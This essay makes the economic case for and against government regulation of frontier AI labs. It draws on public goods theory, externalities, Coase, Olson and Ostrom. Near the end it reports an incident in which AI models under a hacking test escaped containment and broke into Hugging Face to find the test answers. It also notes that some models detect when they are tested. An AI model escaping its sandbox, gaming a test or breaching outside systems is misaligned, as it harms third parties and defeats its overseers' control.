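# Market Failure and AI Safety: The Economic Case for Government Regulation of Frontier AI

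## Public goods, externalities and coordination failure

Economists call it a market failure when people trade freely in their own interests and end up with a worse result than they could have reached together. It happens when nobody can charge for a useful thing, when the costs of a business fall on bystanders, and when people who would all gain from cooperating cannot manage it. Adam Smith used a version of the idea in 1776 to identify which works a government should pay for. Both sides now draw on this theory in the debate over regulating frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters of regulation argue that the market gives these companies too little reason to make their systems safe, while opponents reply that customers, courts and reputation give them reason enough.

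### Public goods

Economists sort goods by rivalry (whether one person's use leaves less for others) and exclusion (whether the owner can keep out people who have not paid). Bread is a private good because a slice that Bob eats is no longer available to anyone else, and the baker can refuse to serve people who do not pay. A public good can be used by one person without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily shut out those who do not pay. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally can walk home by it without dimming it for him, and he cannot easily stop her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson supplied the test of rivalry in 1954 and Richard Musgrave the test of exclusion in 1959. Combining the two tests gives four kinds of good.

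| | Rival (use leaves less for others) | Non-rival (use leaves no less) |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: bread, clothes, houses | Club goods: a film in a half-empty cinema, a streaming service |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resources: fish in the open sea | Public goods: national defence, street lighting, the rules of arithmetic |

A good can move from one category to another. Radio was a public good until technology let broadcasters exclude listeners who had not subscribed. Fish were once so plentiful that one boat's catch did not reduce what others could catch, and they became a common resource only when people began catching them faster than they could breed.

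CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online textbook, treats non-rivalry as the property that matters most, because being able to exclude people does not solve the problem. A cinema with empty seats can turn away people without tickets, but letting them in would cost nothing, so whenever the price keeps someone out, that person loses out and no one gains. The same holds for a method of making AI models safer. The company that discovers it can keep it secret, which denies everyone else the benefit, or publish it and bear the whole cost of developing it.

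### How much of a public good is enough

With a private good, each buyer goes on until the last unit is worth just its price to them. Samuelson's paper of 1954, two and a half pages long and very abstract, contains the matching rule for public goods. Everybody consumes the same total, so one has to add up what an extra unit is worth to all the users together. Society should provide the good up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

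MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what the first person would give up for one more unit, n is the number of people, and MC is what that unit costs to produce.

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* also derive the rule in words, using two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy. Suppose one more square foot adds 10 to the rent, and Cecil would pay up to 6 for it and Dorothy up to 5. Neither would pay the full 10 alone, but together they value the extra space at 11, so both gain if they take the larger flat and split the extra rent, with Cecil paying, say, 5.50 and Dorothy 4.50.

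In an example from the notes, private buying of a public good falls further short of the right amount as more people share the good. Each person's benefit from Y units is √Y, so the marginal benefit is 1/(2√Y), and each unit costs 1. One person buying only for themselves stops when their marginal benefit equals 1, at a quarter of a unit. For two people, the marginal benefits add up to 1/√Y, which equals 1 at one unit, so selfish buying provides a quarter of the right amount. For six people, the right amount is nine units, but selfish buying still provides only a quarter of a unit, because once someone has bought that much, nobody else wants to add to it.

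Some goods come whole or not at all, and for those the rule is to go ahead if everyone's willingness to pay, added together, exceeds the cost. Take a safety technique that costs 30 to develop and would be worth 10 to each of six parties. In all it is worth 60, twice its cost. But a party that bought it alone would pay 30 for a benefit of 10 and lose 20, so nobody buys it. Sharing the bill seems the obvious answer, at 5 each for a benefit of 10. Suppose, though, that whoever volunteers splits the 30 equally, and that the technique is open to all once it exists. Each party then faces these sums:

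| Number of other parties that pay | Net gain if you pay | Net gain if you do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

In every row the party does better by not paying. All six parties reason this way, so nobody pays and they miss a possible gain of 30. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that in the worst case there are no free riders, because the good is never provided.

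If the six agree that the project goes ahead only when all of them sign, none can refuse and still benefit from it. But this also makes each member's consent indispensable, and *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) points out that a member in that position can bargain for bribes.

A government can solve this problem by taxing each party 5 and buying the technique. It first has to know that the technique is worth 60, and a party that expects to be taxed according to its stated benefit will understate that benefit. Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), wrote of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best outcome. Economists have since designed schemes that give parties an incentive to report honestly, but they are expensive. In the Groves-Clarke mechanism, each party states its net benefit and receives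 a side payment equal to the sum of what all the others stated. Each of the six parties has a net benefit of 5 after its share of the cost, so the scheme would pay each of them 25, or 150 in all, to decide on a purchase of 30.

Some parties can also lose even when the total value exceeds the cost. If five parties each valued the technique at 12 and the sixth valued it at nothing, the total would still be 60, but an equal tax would leave the sixth party 5 worse off. Comparing the total with the cost does not show whether that is fair.

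Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts that early critics complained that much of what governments provide, from highways to hospitals, is not a public good in Samuelson's sense. Samuelson agreed. He had meant the definition as an extreme case, with most real goods falling between it and purely private goods such as bread. Hammond also observes that Samuelson's policy conclusion was a negative one, about what would not work. Showing that the market undersupplies a good does not by itself show that the government should supply it.

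### Externalities and Pigou's tax

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The standard examples are factory smoke, which is a cost, and a honey producer's bees pollinating the orchard next door, which is a benefit. Public goods always create externalities, since whoever pays for one benefits others too. But not every externality comes from a public good, since the orchard owner may benefit from the bees even where the beekeeper could have prevented it.

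The English economist Arthur Pigou built the idea into a general account of market failure. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he wrote that industrialists care about the private net product of their operations, not the social one. They count what they earn and leave out what everyone else gains or loses. Where the private and social products differ, self-interest puts resources in the wrong place. Pigou's preferred remedy, according to the teaching handout *Pigou on externalities*, was a tax that closes the gap.

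Suppose a factory earns 9 on its first batch, then 7, 5, 3 and 1 on the next four, and each batch does 4 worth of damage to people downstream. Without regulation, the owner makes all five batches, earns 25 and does damage of 20, which leaves society 5 better off. Each of the last two batches earns less than the damage it does. A tax of 4 per batch makes both unprofitable, so the owner stops at three. Earnings before tax are now 21, the damage is 12, and society is 9 better off. The tax has made the owner internalise the harm, which means bearing a cost that would otherwise fall on others and taking it into account.

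The tax does not end pollution, because the first three batches are worth more than they destroy. And the tax collector never had to find out what the factory earns. The damage per batch was enough. That is a great convenience where officials can measure the damage and no help at all where they cannot. For helpful externalities the same reasoning leads to a subsidy, and the encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* gives flu vaccination as an example. (Ronald Coase later objected that the parties can sometimes strike a bargain by themselves, with no tax.)

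If criminals use an AI company's model to defraud people or break into computers, some of the losses fall on victims who never bought anything from the company, just as a factory's pollution harms people who aren't its customers. Estimating the losses from each model is far harder than measuring a factory's pollution.

### Why groups fail to act on a shared interest

The people downstream may not band together to pay for a lawyer, even if they would all benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to further their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, and one person's help makes no noticeable difference. Before Olson, many economists and political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest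 would act on it, much as a single person would.

Olson's model for this was the competitive market. All wheat farmers would like a higher price, and they could have one if they all grew less. But a single farmer who grows less just has less to sell at the same low price. Sceptics replied that loyalty and shared ideals matter more in organisations than in markets, and Olson answered with the example of the nation state. It can draw on patriotism, a common culture and often an ideology, and everyone needs the law and order it provides, yet no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so they all levy taxes.

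What decides the matter, for Olson, is whether members notice one another's contributions, and that depends mostly on numbers. David Hume had remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot. Olson turned the remark into a classification, and the safety technique that costs 30 fits it well:

- In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough to pay for everything alone. If one of the six parties valued the technique at 35, it would buy the technique and the other five would pay nothing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.
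- In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay alone, but each notices what the others do. Six parties that gain 10 apiece are such a group. They may reach an agreement or they may not, and theory cannot tell which.
- In a *latent* group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Spread the same benefit of 60 over six thousand people and each gains a hundredth of a unit, which is hardly worth a phone call, let alone the cost of organising the other 5,999.

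Large groups do sometimes organise, on this account through selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and associations of doctors and lawyers offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. Many groups have no such incentives to offer. Olson's (2008) economics dictionary article, *collective action*, lists consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed among those who mostly lack an organisation that works for their common interest.

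The frontier labs look like what Olson called an intermediate group, since they are few and watch one another closely. The people an AI accident might harm are a latent group. Even so, the labs may not be able to settle matters among themselves, because they are rivals in one market. Olson distinguished such rivals from groups that welcome new members, such as a lobby that collects dues. Rivals who want to restrain themselves jointly usually need every firm to take part, since any firm that stays out can take the others' customers. Because the deal depends on every firm, each one can hold out for better terms.

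### Two kinds of coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than one they could have reached by acting together. Two situations can produce such a failure, and they call for different remedies.

Imagine two labs, A and B. Each can take care, by testing a model thoroughly before release, or hurry. In the tables below, a higher number is better, and A's payoff comes first.

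*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A hurries** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 5 by hurrying and 4 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. So A hurries whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The six parties in the safety technique example were in much the same position.

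Talking does not solve the problem, because lab A would promise to take care, hope that B believed it, and then hurry. Letting each lab inspect the other does not help by itself either, because a lab that knows its rival is being careful can still get 5 by hurrying. The labs need enforcement. Hurrying is better than taking care by exactly 1 whatever the other lab does, so a penalty of more than 1 for hurrying reverses the choice. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to exceed 2. The penalty need not come from a government, because parties who meet repeatedly can punish a defection by refusing to cooperate later. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that monitoring and punishment use up resources that the parties would have saved had they cooperated unprompted.

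*Assurance game*

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A lab that hurries alone now gets 3 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. A now prefers to take care if B does, since 4 beats 3, but still prefers to hurry if B hurries, since 2 beats 1. This is an assurance game, in which each party wants to cooperate provided the others do. Mutual care is stable once the labs reach it, but mutual haste is stable too, and two labs that both prefer mutual care can get stuck hurrying because each suspects the other will hurry.

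Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will take care. A's expected payoff is then 4p + (1 − p) from taking care and 3p + 2(1 − p) from hurrying, so taking care is better when p is above one half. This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows. Suppose there are six, and taking care is the better choice only if all the others take care too. If A thinks each of the other five is 80 per cent likely to be careful, and that they decide independently, the chance that all five are careful is only about a third, so A hurries. A would slow down only if its estimate for each rival passed 87 per cent.

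Here, communication may be enough. A lab's promise to take care is believable because a lab that expects the others to keep their promises gains nothing by breaking its own. If the labs do not trust each other's promises, a way to check each other's behavior can replace trust, without the threat of fines.

A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game look the same to an outside observer, who in both cases sees labs hurrying and hears their managers say they would rather not. The games differ in how much a lab would gain by hurrying alone, and that gain can change. If customers leave a reckless lab, or a court makes it pay damages, and this reduces its gain from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is ultimately about how large this gain is.

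### The tools of government

Adam Smith wrote that a government should maintain public works that benefit a great society but could never repay the expense to any individual or small group. John Stuart Mill gave lighthouses as an example, reasoning that nobody could make passing ships pay a toll. Governments can also address market failures in other ways. CORE Econ pairs broadcasting with public provision and subsidy, carbon emissions with taxes, regulation and quotas, and overfishing with regulation and quotas. The following list adds the law of damages and the assurance game to these tools.

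| Tool | What the government does | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct provision | Pays for the good out of taxes and opens it to all | Public goods that no seller can charge for |
| Subsidy | Pays part of the cost of a private activity | Helpful externalities, such as research that other firms can copy |
| Tax | Charges for each unit of harm | Harmful externalities that officials can measure |
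| Standards | Sets a limit or a minimum and punishes breaches | Harms too hard to price or too grave to permit for a fee; prisoner's dilemmas among competitors |
| Liability law | Lets victims recover their losses in court | Harmful externalities with a known victim and a culprit who can pay |
| Convening | Brings the parties together and helps them check one another's claims | Assurance games |

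Taxes, standards and liability law can all make a firm bear the cost of the harm it does, but they require different information at different times. To set a tax, officials need to know the size of the harm in advance. To write a standard, they need to know which precautions work. A court can assess the harm after it has happened, but the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

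Unlike a tax or a lawsuit, a standard can set a single limit that binds every competitor at once, so no firm loses ground to a rival by obeying it. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma cannot arrange such a limit themselves, though in an assurance game they may need less than a binding rule. Officials can also misuse or mishandle any of these tools, a problem studied in public choice theory.

Whether frontier labs need any of this depends on facts the theory does not supply. The first is whether the labs' customers pay for safety or its benefits go mainly to people outside the sale. The second is whether, if all the labs would be better off with more care, each wants to hurry whatever the others do or only because it expects them to hurry. The third is whether a government, with the knowledge and motives that real governments have, could do better than the labs would if left alone.

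## Why markets sometimes cope and governments sometimes fail

Pigou's case for taxing the polluting factory depends on the owner and the people downstream not settling the matter themselves. Economists who distrust his remedy reply that people often strike bargains or make their own rules, and that governments have failings too.

### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's farm. The third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him an extra $3 a year. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to have the steer gone, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 a year after upkeep. The law affects which of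 the two is richer but not the size of the herd.

George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start.

Coase also objected to treating one side as the culprit. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and the cattle eat $3 of it. The cheapest solution is to leave the field unplanted, which loses only the farmer's $2 profit. A cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage can pay the farmer $2.50 not to plant, and both gain. An official who charged the cattle-raiser for the full $3 of damage would be charging more than the $2 lost by leaving the field unplanted.

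Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The factory's fourth batch earned the owner 3 and did 4 of damage, so a bargain to stop it would create a gain of 1. If bargaining costs more than 1, it will not happen, and the starting rights decide the outcome. The owner will then stop at three batches only if they must pay for the damage.

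### What breaks the bargain

A large number of parties can by itself make a deal cost more to negotiate than it would gain them. Coase thought this was normally true of smoke, which may affect a vast number of people in many different trades, and he accepted that direct regulation might work better there. Even a few parties can fail to reach a deal if they have to spend money before talks begin, for instance on lawyers. Anderlini and Felli, in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001), showed that the parties cannot solve this problem by first negotiating who pays these costs, because that negotiation has upfront costs of its own.

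Private information is another obstacle. Joseph Farrell, in *Information and the Coase Theorem* (1987), argued that the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely. Eric Maskin, in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (1994), illustrated the difficulty with an apple-grower who would like a neighbour to keep more bees. Suppose another hive is worth 10 to the grower, who knows only that its cost to the beekeeper is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 10. An offer of 10 would always succeed but leave the grower no gain. The most profitable offer on average is 5, but the beekeeper refuses it whenever the hive costs more than that, so half the time a deal that could have benefited both falls through.

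Maskin replied that this problem has little to do with externalities, since a single buyer and a single seller have the same trouble trading ordinary goods. With many growers and many beekeepers, a market price would solve it if the beekeepers could keep their bees away from growers who had not paid. If they could not, each grower would do better by refusing to sign a contract and benefiting from the bees that others paid for. Maskin proposed a law requiring growers who do not sign to pay the fee that the signers agreed on. Officials would not need to know what pollination is worth, but the signers would have to agree on a good contract, which he conceded is harder in a large group.

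Even when everyone has full information, a bargain can fail because parties are free to stay away. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson pointed out that a truly voluntary deal has two stages: each party decides whether to take part, and then those who do bargain with one another. The safety technique in the earlier example costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of six parties, so each gains 5 if they all share the bill equally. If one stays away, the other five still gain by buying it at 6 each, and the absentee gets the full 10 for nothing. The six could vow to buy only if everyone signs, but if one stayed away, the other five would each gain 4 by breaking the vow.

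Suppose the purchase goes ahead only if at least four of the six potential buyers join, since three would only break even. Four could then pay while the other two ride free, but nothing determines which four pay. If the six decide independently and each has the same chance of joining, then joining and staying out are equally attractive when that chance is about 43 per cent. Four or more then join only about 22 per cent of the time. Dixit and Olson's own model produced outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even a very small bargaining cost was enough to disrupt the efficient outcome. They proposed a kind of coercion to restore it.

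Defenders of Coase can object that this isn't a fair test, because the theorem assumes clear property rights and nobody has the right to exclude others from such a good. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011), Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example of a good whose owner can exclude people. Two families live on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy together, they choose the good cable and gain 8 each. But if family A refuses to take part, family B does best to buy the poor cable and then sell A access for 10. A then gains 10 and B gains 5, so A does better by holding out than by joining. If both hold out, neither gets electricity. The example relies on the debatable assumption that a family refusing to take part cannot first make an offer of its own. In the model in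 their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties do reach efficient bargains, but voluntary deals among three or more can leave public goods undersupplied.

### The lighthouse dispute

For about two centuries, English lighthouses were funded by something close to Maskin's compulsory fee. Mill and Samuelson had both cited the lighthouse as a service that the state must provide or pay for. Coase, in *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), complained that no economist had studied how lighthouses were financed. He found that between 1610 and 1675 Trinity House, the seamen's guild responsible for sea marks, built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in England and Wales in 1820.

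A builder would collect signatures from shipowners who wanted a lighthouse and then obtain a patent from the Crown. The patent let him charge a toll on every ship that passed, which agents collected when the ship reached port. Some lighthouse owners grew rich, and when Parliament decided in 1836 to bring all the lighthouses under Trinity House, the owners of the Skerries light received £445,000. Coase concluded that economists should stop citing the lighthouse as something only a government could provide, though he did not claim to have shown how best to organise the service.

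Coase's critics examined the lighthouse patents more closely. Van Zandt, in *Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993), argued that no clear line separates private from government provision. According to a summary of his work by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the owners needed permission to build, enjoyed monopoly privileges and relied on fees that the government mandated and collected. Bertrand, in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (2006), also challenged Coase's conclusion, and reported that the Crown fixed the dues and enforced them, if necessary, with fines or prison.

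At least one privately run navigation light made a profit without the state's help in collecting charges. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) studies a lightship that two businessmen moored at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, in 1731. Its income came from advance subscriptions and charges at the ports. Trinity House opposed it as a breach of its own rights and blocked plans for more. The location probably helped, since most ships passing the Nore were travelling to or from London and so were easy to find.

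Private owners also charged more than Trinity House. *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) compares the dues charged in 1831. Private owners charged an average of 0.71 pence per ton, and Trinity House charged 0.40. After adjusting for location and type of light, Trinity House's dues were 58 per cent lower, though that estimate rests on only 27 lighthouses. Part of the reason was scale, as private owners employed 682 collectors for 11 lighthouses while Trinity House employed 102 for 39.

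Coase was right that private parties could build and run lighthouses, but in nearly every case the state had to make ships pay for them.

### Communities that make their own rules

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, described groups that maintained a shared resource without selling it off or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who enforces it may keep half of the fines. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers draw lots each September for numbered fishing spots and then move along one spot each day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best ones. This system needs hardly any policing, because a fisher who finds someone else in his good spot will object at once.

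From these and other cases, Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
- Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The people who monitor compliance are users themselves or answer to the users.
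- Sanctions are graduated, starting small and rising for repeated or serious breaches.
- Members have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

Stable membership supports these arrangements, since people who expect to deal with one another for decades have a reason to protect their reputations. Members who monitor one another can see that the others are keeping to the rules, which is what players in an assurance game need to know. A small first fine lets an offender know that somebody has noticed, without driving out someone who made a mistake or had a bad year.

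These communities show that people can sometimes solve a free-rider problem without a government. But the groups Ostrom studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and she deliberately excluded cases where users could seriously harm outsiders. Villagers have good reason to stop overgrazing, because they bear the loss themselves, but much less reason to stop polluting a stream that supplies a town further down the valley.

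### How governments fail

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz accused economists of comparing real markets with ideal governments, a habit he called the nirvana approach. He was answering Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz argued that even if a market falls short of an ideal, this does not prove that any available alternative would come closer.

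Officials may lack the motive to do better. Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation mostly serves the industry it governs, which is now called regulatory capture. If a rule moves 50 units of money from a million customers to five firms, each firm gains 10 and has a reason to lobby for it, while no customer loses enough to notice. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to enter the market since the regulator's creation in 1938. Carvão, Adler and colleagues note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that capture, which does not require bribery, often works through the industry's greater expertise, its influence over the agenda and the movement of staff between regulator and firm.

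Public scrutiny can weaken regulatory capture. Dunn and colleagues found that Trinity House cut the dues at its five highest-earning lights from an average of 0.8 pence per ton to 0.3 after a parliamentary committee criticised its high charges in 1822. A firm's support for regulation does not prove capture, a charge that AI companies now face too. Firms stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a rule, because each wants its rivals to be bound by it. The content of the rule is better evidence. A licence that only large firms can afford suggests capture, whereas a limit that burdens incumbents at least as much as newcomers suggests that firms are trying to escape the dilemma. Many real rules serve both purposes to some degree.

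Even honest officials can lack the knowledge they need, especially about new technology. Carvão and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can still change a technology's course while it is young but cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Officials' incentives can make matters worse, because they may be blamed for an accident that everyone sees but are seldom blamed when a useful product never reaches the market.

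### Comparing two imperfect arrangements

The test that follows from Coase and Demsetz is to compare the harm that remains under private arrangements with the harm that remains under the regulation a real government would produce, and to add to the second figure everything the regulation costs. Suppose officials taxing the factory misjudge the damage, which is really 4 per batch:

| Tax per batch | Batches made | Net gain to society |
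|---|---|---|
| 0 (no regulation) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Officials who are wrong by half still do better than no tax at all. Those who double the true figure achieve nothing, and any higher estimate risks doing harm. Running the scheme also costs money. If it costs 2, the tax is worth having at 2, 4 or 6 but not at 8. If it costs 5, even a perfect tax is a mistake, because the most it can add is 4. (How real regulation has scored is a matter for the historical record.)

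Applying the test to AI requires four kinds of fact:

- *The number of parties.* A handful of labs might bargain or police one another. Millions of possible victims cannot take part in the bargain, and one that leaves them out may ignore their losses.
- *Whether others can observe conduct.* Alanya's fishers could see who was in their spot. If outsiders cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, private agreements are hard to enforce, but so are government rules.
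- *Whether the harm is reversible.* In the table, a tax that is too low by 2 costs society the same as one that is too high by 2. That symmetry disappears if a mistake in one direction is permanent. Where people can repair the damage, a government can afford to wait and learn. Where they cannot, waiting may cost more than a clumsy rule, although a rule that permanently shuts out a valuable technology does lasting harm as well.
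- *The competence of the regulator.* This covers whether officials can judge the danger roughly right, whether they can do so without relying on the firms they regulate, and whether they can correct a bad rule before it does more harm than the market would have done.

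## Which parts of AI safety firms have too little reason to provide

Frontier labs would do some safety work even if no law required it. If a bank's customer service model invents account balances, the bank will stop paying for it, so the lab has to fix the problem or lose the customer. The same bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a criminal on another continent. People call both AI safety, but accuracy for the bank is close to a private good, while refusing to help criminals benefits people who never paid for it.

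### Six kinds of safety work

| Kind of safety work | Who benefits | Can the firm shut out non-payers? | What it would supply unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Mainly paying customers | Yes | Most of what customers notice |
| Safety research | All labs and their users | Only while it stays secret | Mainly work that also improves the product |
| Methods for testing models | Labs, buyers and governments | Only while they stay secret | Enough for its own decisions |
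| Incident reports | Rivals, officials and possible victims | Not once it publishes them | Very little |
| Security of model weights | The firm, and anyone a thief might harm | Not the possible victims | Enough to protect its own property |
| Avoiding a catastrophe | Everyone | No | Far less than the total benefit justifies |

Reliability is the part of AI safety most like an ordinary good such as bread, because the customer who pays for it gets most of the benefit. A lab may still supply too little safety to its business customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushed those firms to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider could spend too little, because it did not collect the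 full value of its safety work.

The benefits of research spread beyond the firm that pays for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, points out that computing power, funding and skilled staff are rival and excludable, while the knowledge they produce is usually neither. A lab can keep a new method for interpreting a model's inner workings to itself for a while, but the method eventually tends to influence the whole field.

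Safety research can also make models more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. They list monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as work that a lab can clearly separate from capabilities. Other work is hard to separate, such as making a model more reliable or training it to pursue the goals its developers intend. A capability gain can lead a lab to pay for safety research it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, nobody bought a technique that cost 30 and was worth 10 to each of six parties. If it also raised its developer's profits by 25, the developer would gain 35 and pay for it alone. But the extra profit may last only while rivals lack the technique, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep it secret.

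Sharing such work is also risky because others could use it to build more powerful models sooner. And a lab can describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-washing, so a large safety budget doesn't prove that a lab is supplying much of a public good.

Every lab needs some way of testing its models, if only to avoid an embarrassing release, but tests are still poor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. A better test would help every lab, as well as buyers and governments, so no single lab has reason to spend as much on developing one as it would be worth to them all. A lab also has more reason to publish a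 test its models pass than one they fail.

Labs have some reason to protect their model weights from theft, but too little. Weights are the numbers that a lab obtains by training a model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Suppose a theft would cost the lab 40 and outsiders 160, and better security would cut the chance of a theft by five percentage points. The improvement is worth 2 to the lab and 10 to everyone together. If it costs 6, the lab will not buy it. The lab would buy an equally effective improvement that cost less than 2, and this would protect outsiders too.

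Incident reports are the part of AI safety that a self-interested firm has the least reason to provide. A firm that publishes one risks lawsuits and bad press, while most of the benefit goes to rivals who can avoid the same mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible for the break-in. Hugging Face had no say in whether to run the test or how to contain it.

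Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, called in outside specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI's models had also used accounts on four other services. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models also compromised the data of another company's customer.

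OpenAI also bore part of the harm itself. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power to investigate, though this may have come from its existing research budget. The company also slowed its research to improve security. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its handling of the breach could affect what investors would pay for them.

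Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the complete records of what the models had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. But OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models for its defence. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, Delangue wanted researchers and developers to use the computing power to build defences, and he chose not to sue.

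It is uncertain whether a lawsuit would have succeeded. The law firm Foley Hoag noted in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) that the main US computer crime statute requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI had intended the breach, though a negligence claim might fit better. The firm also quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs that a lab's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality".

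The records demanded were a public good. Researchers everywhere could learn from them, while OpenAI would probably have to reveal how its systems behave with the safeguards loosened. Even the limited information that came out was useful to a competitor. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response to the breach and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Meta later reported something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

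Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed it five days later. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had not known about the break-in until Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI.

One accident does not prove that OpenAI spent too little on containment, because careful firms have accidents too. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, which would make the accident an ordinary human error rather than a new kind of risk. Either way, OpenAI decided how much to spend on containment, and other companies bore part of the damage when containment failed.

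### Harms that are harder to trace

Hugging Face found out who had harmed it, but some harms are hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues argue that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are difficult to trace, diffuse or delayed. One of their examples is sexual imagery made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The price of the product doesn't reflect the victim's suffering. Courts may not correct this, because responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the people who use it, and because much of the evidence about what went wrong is private.

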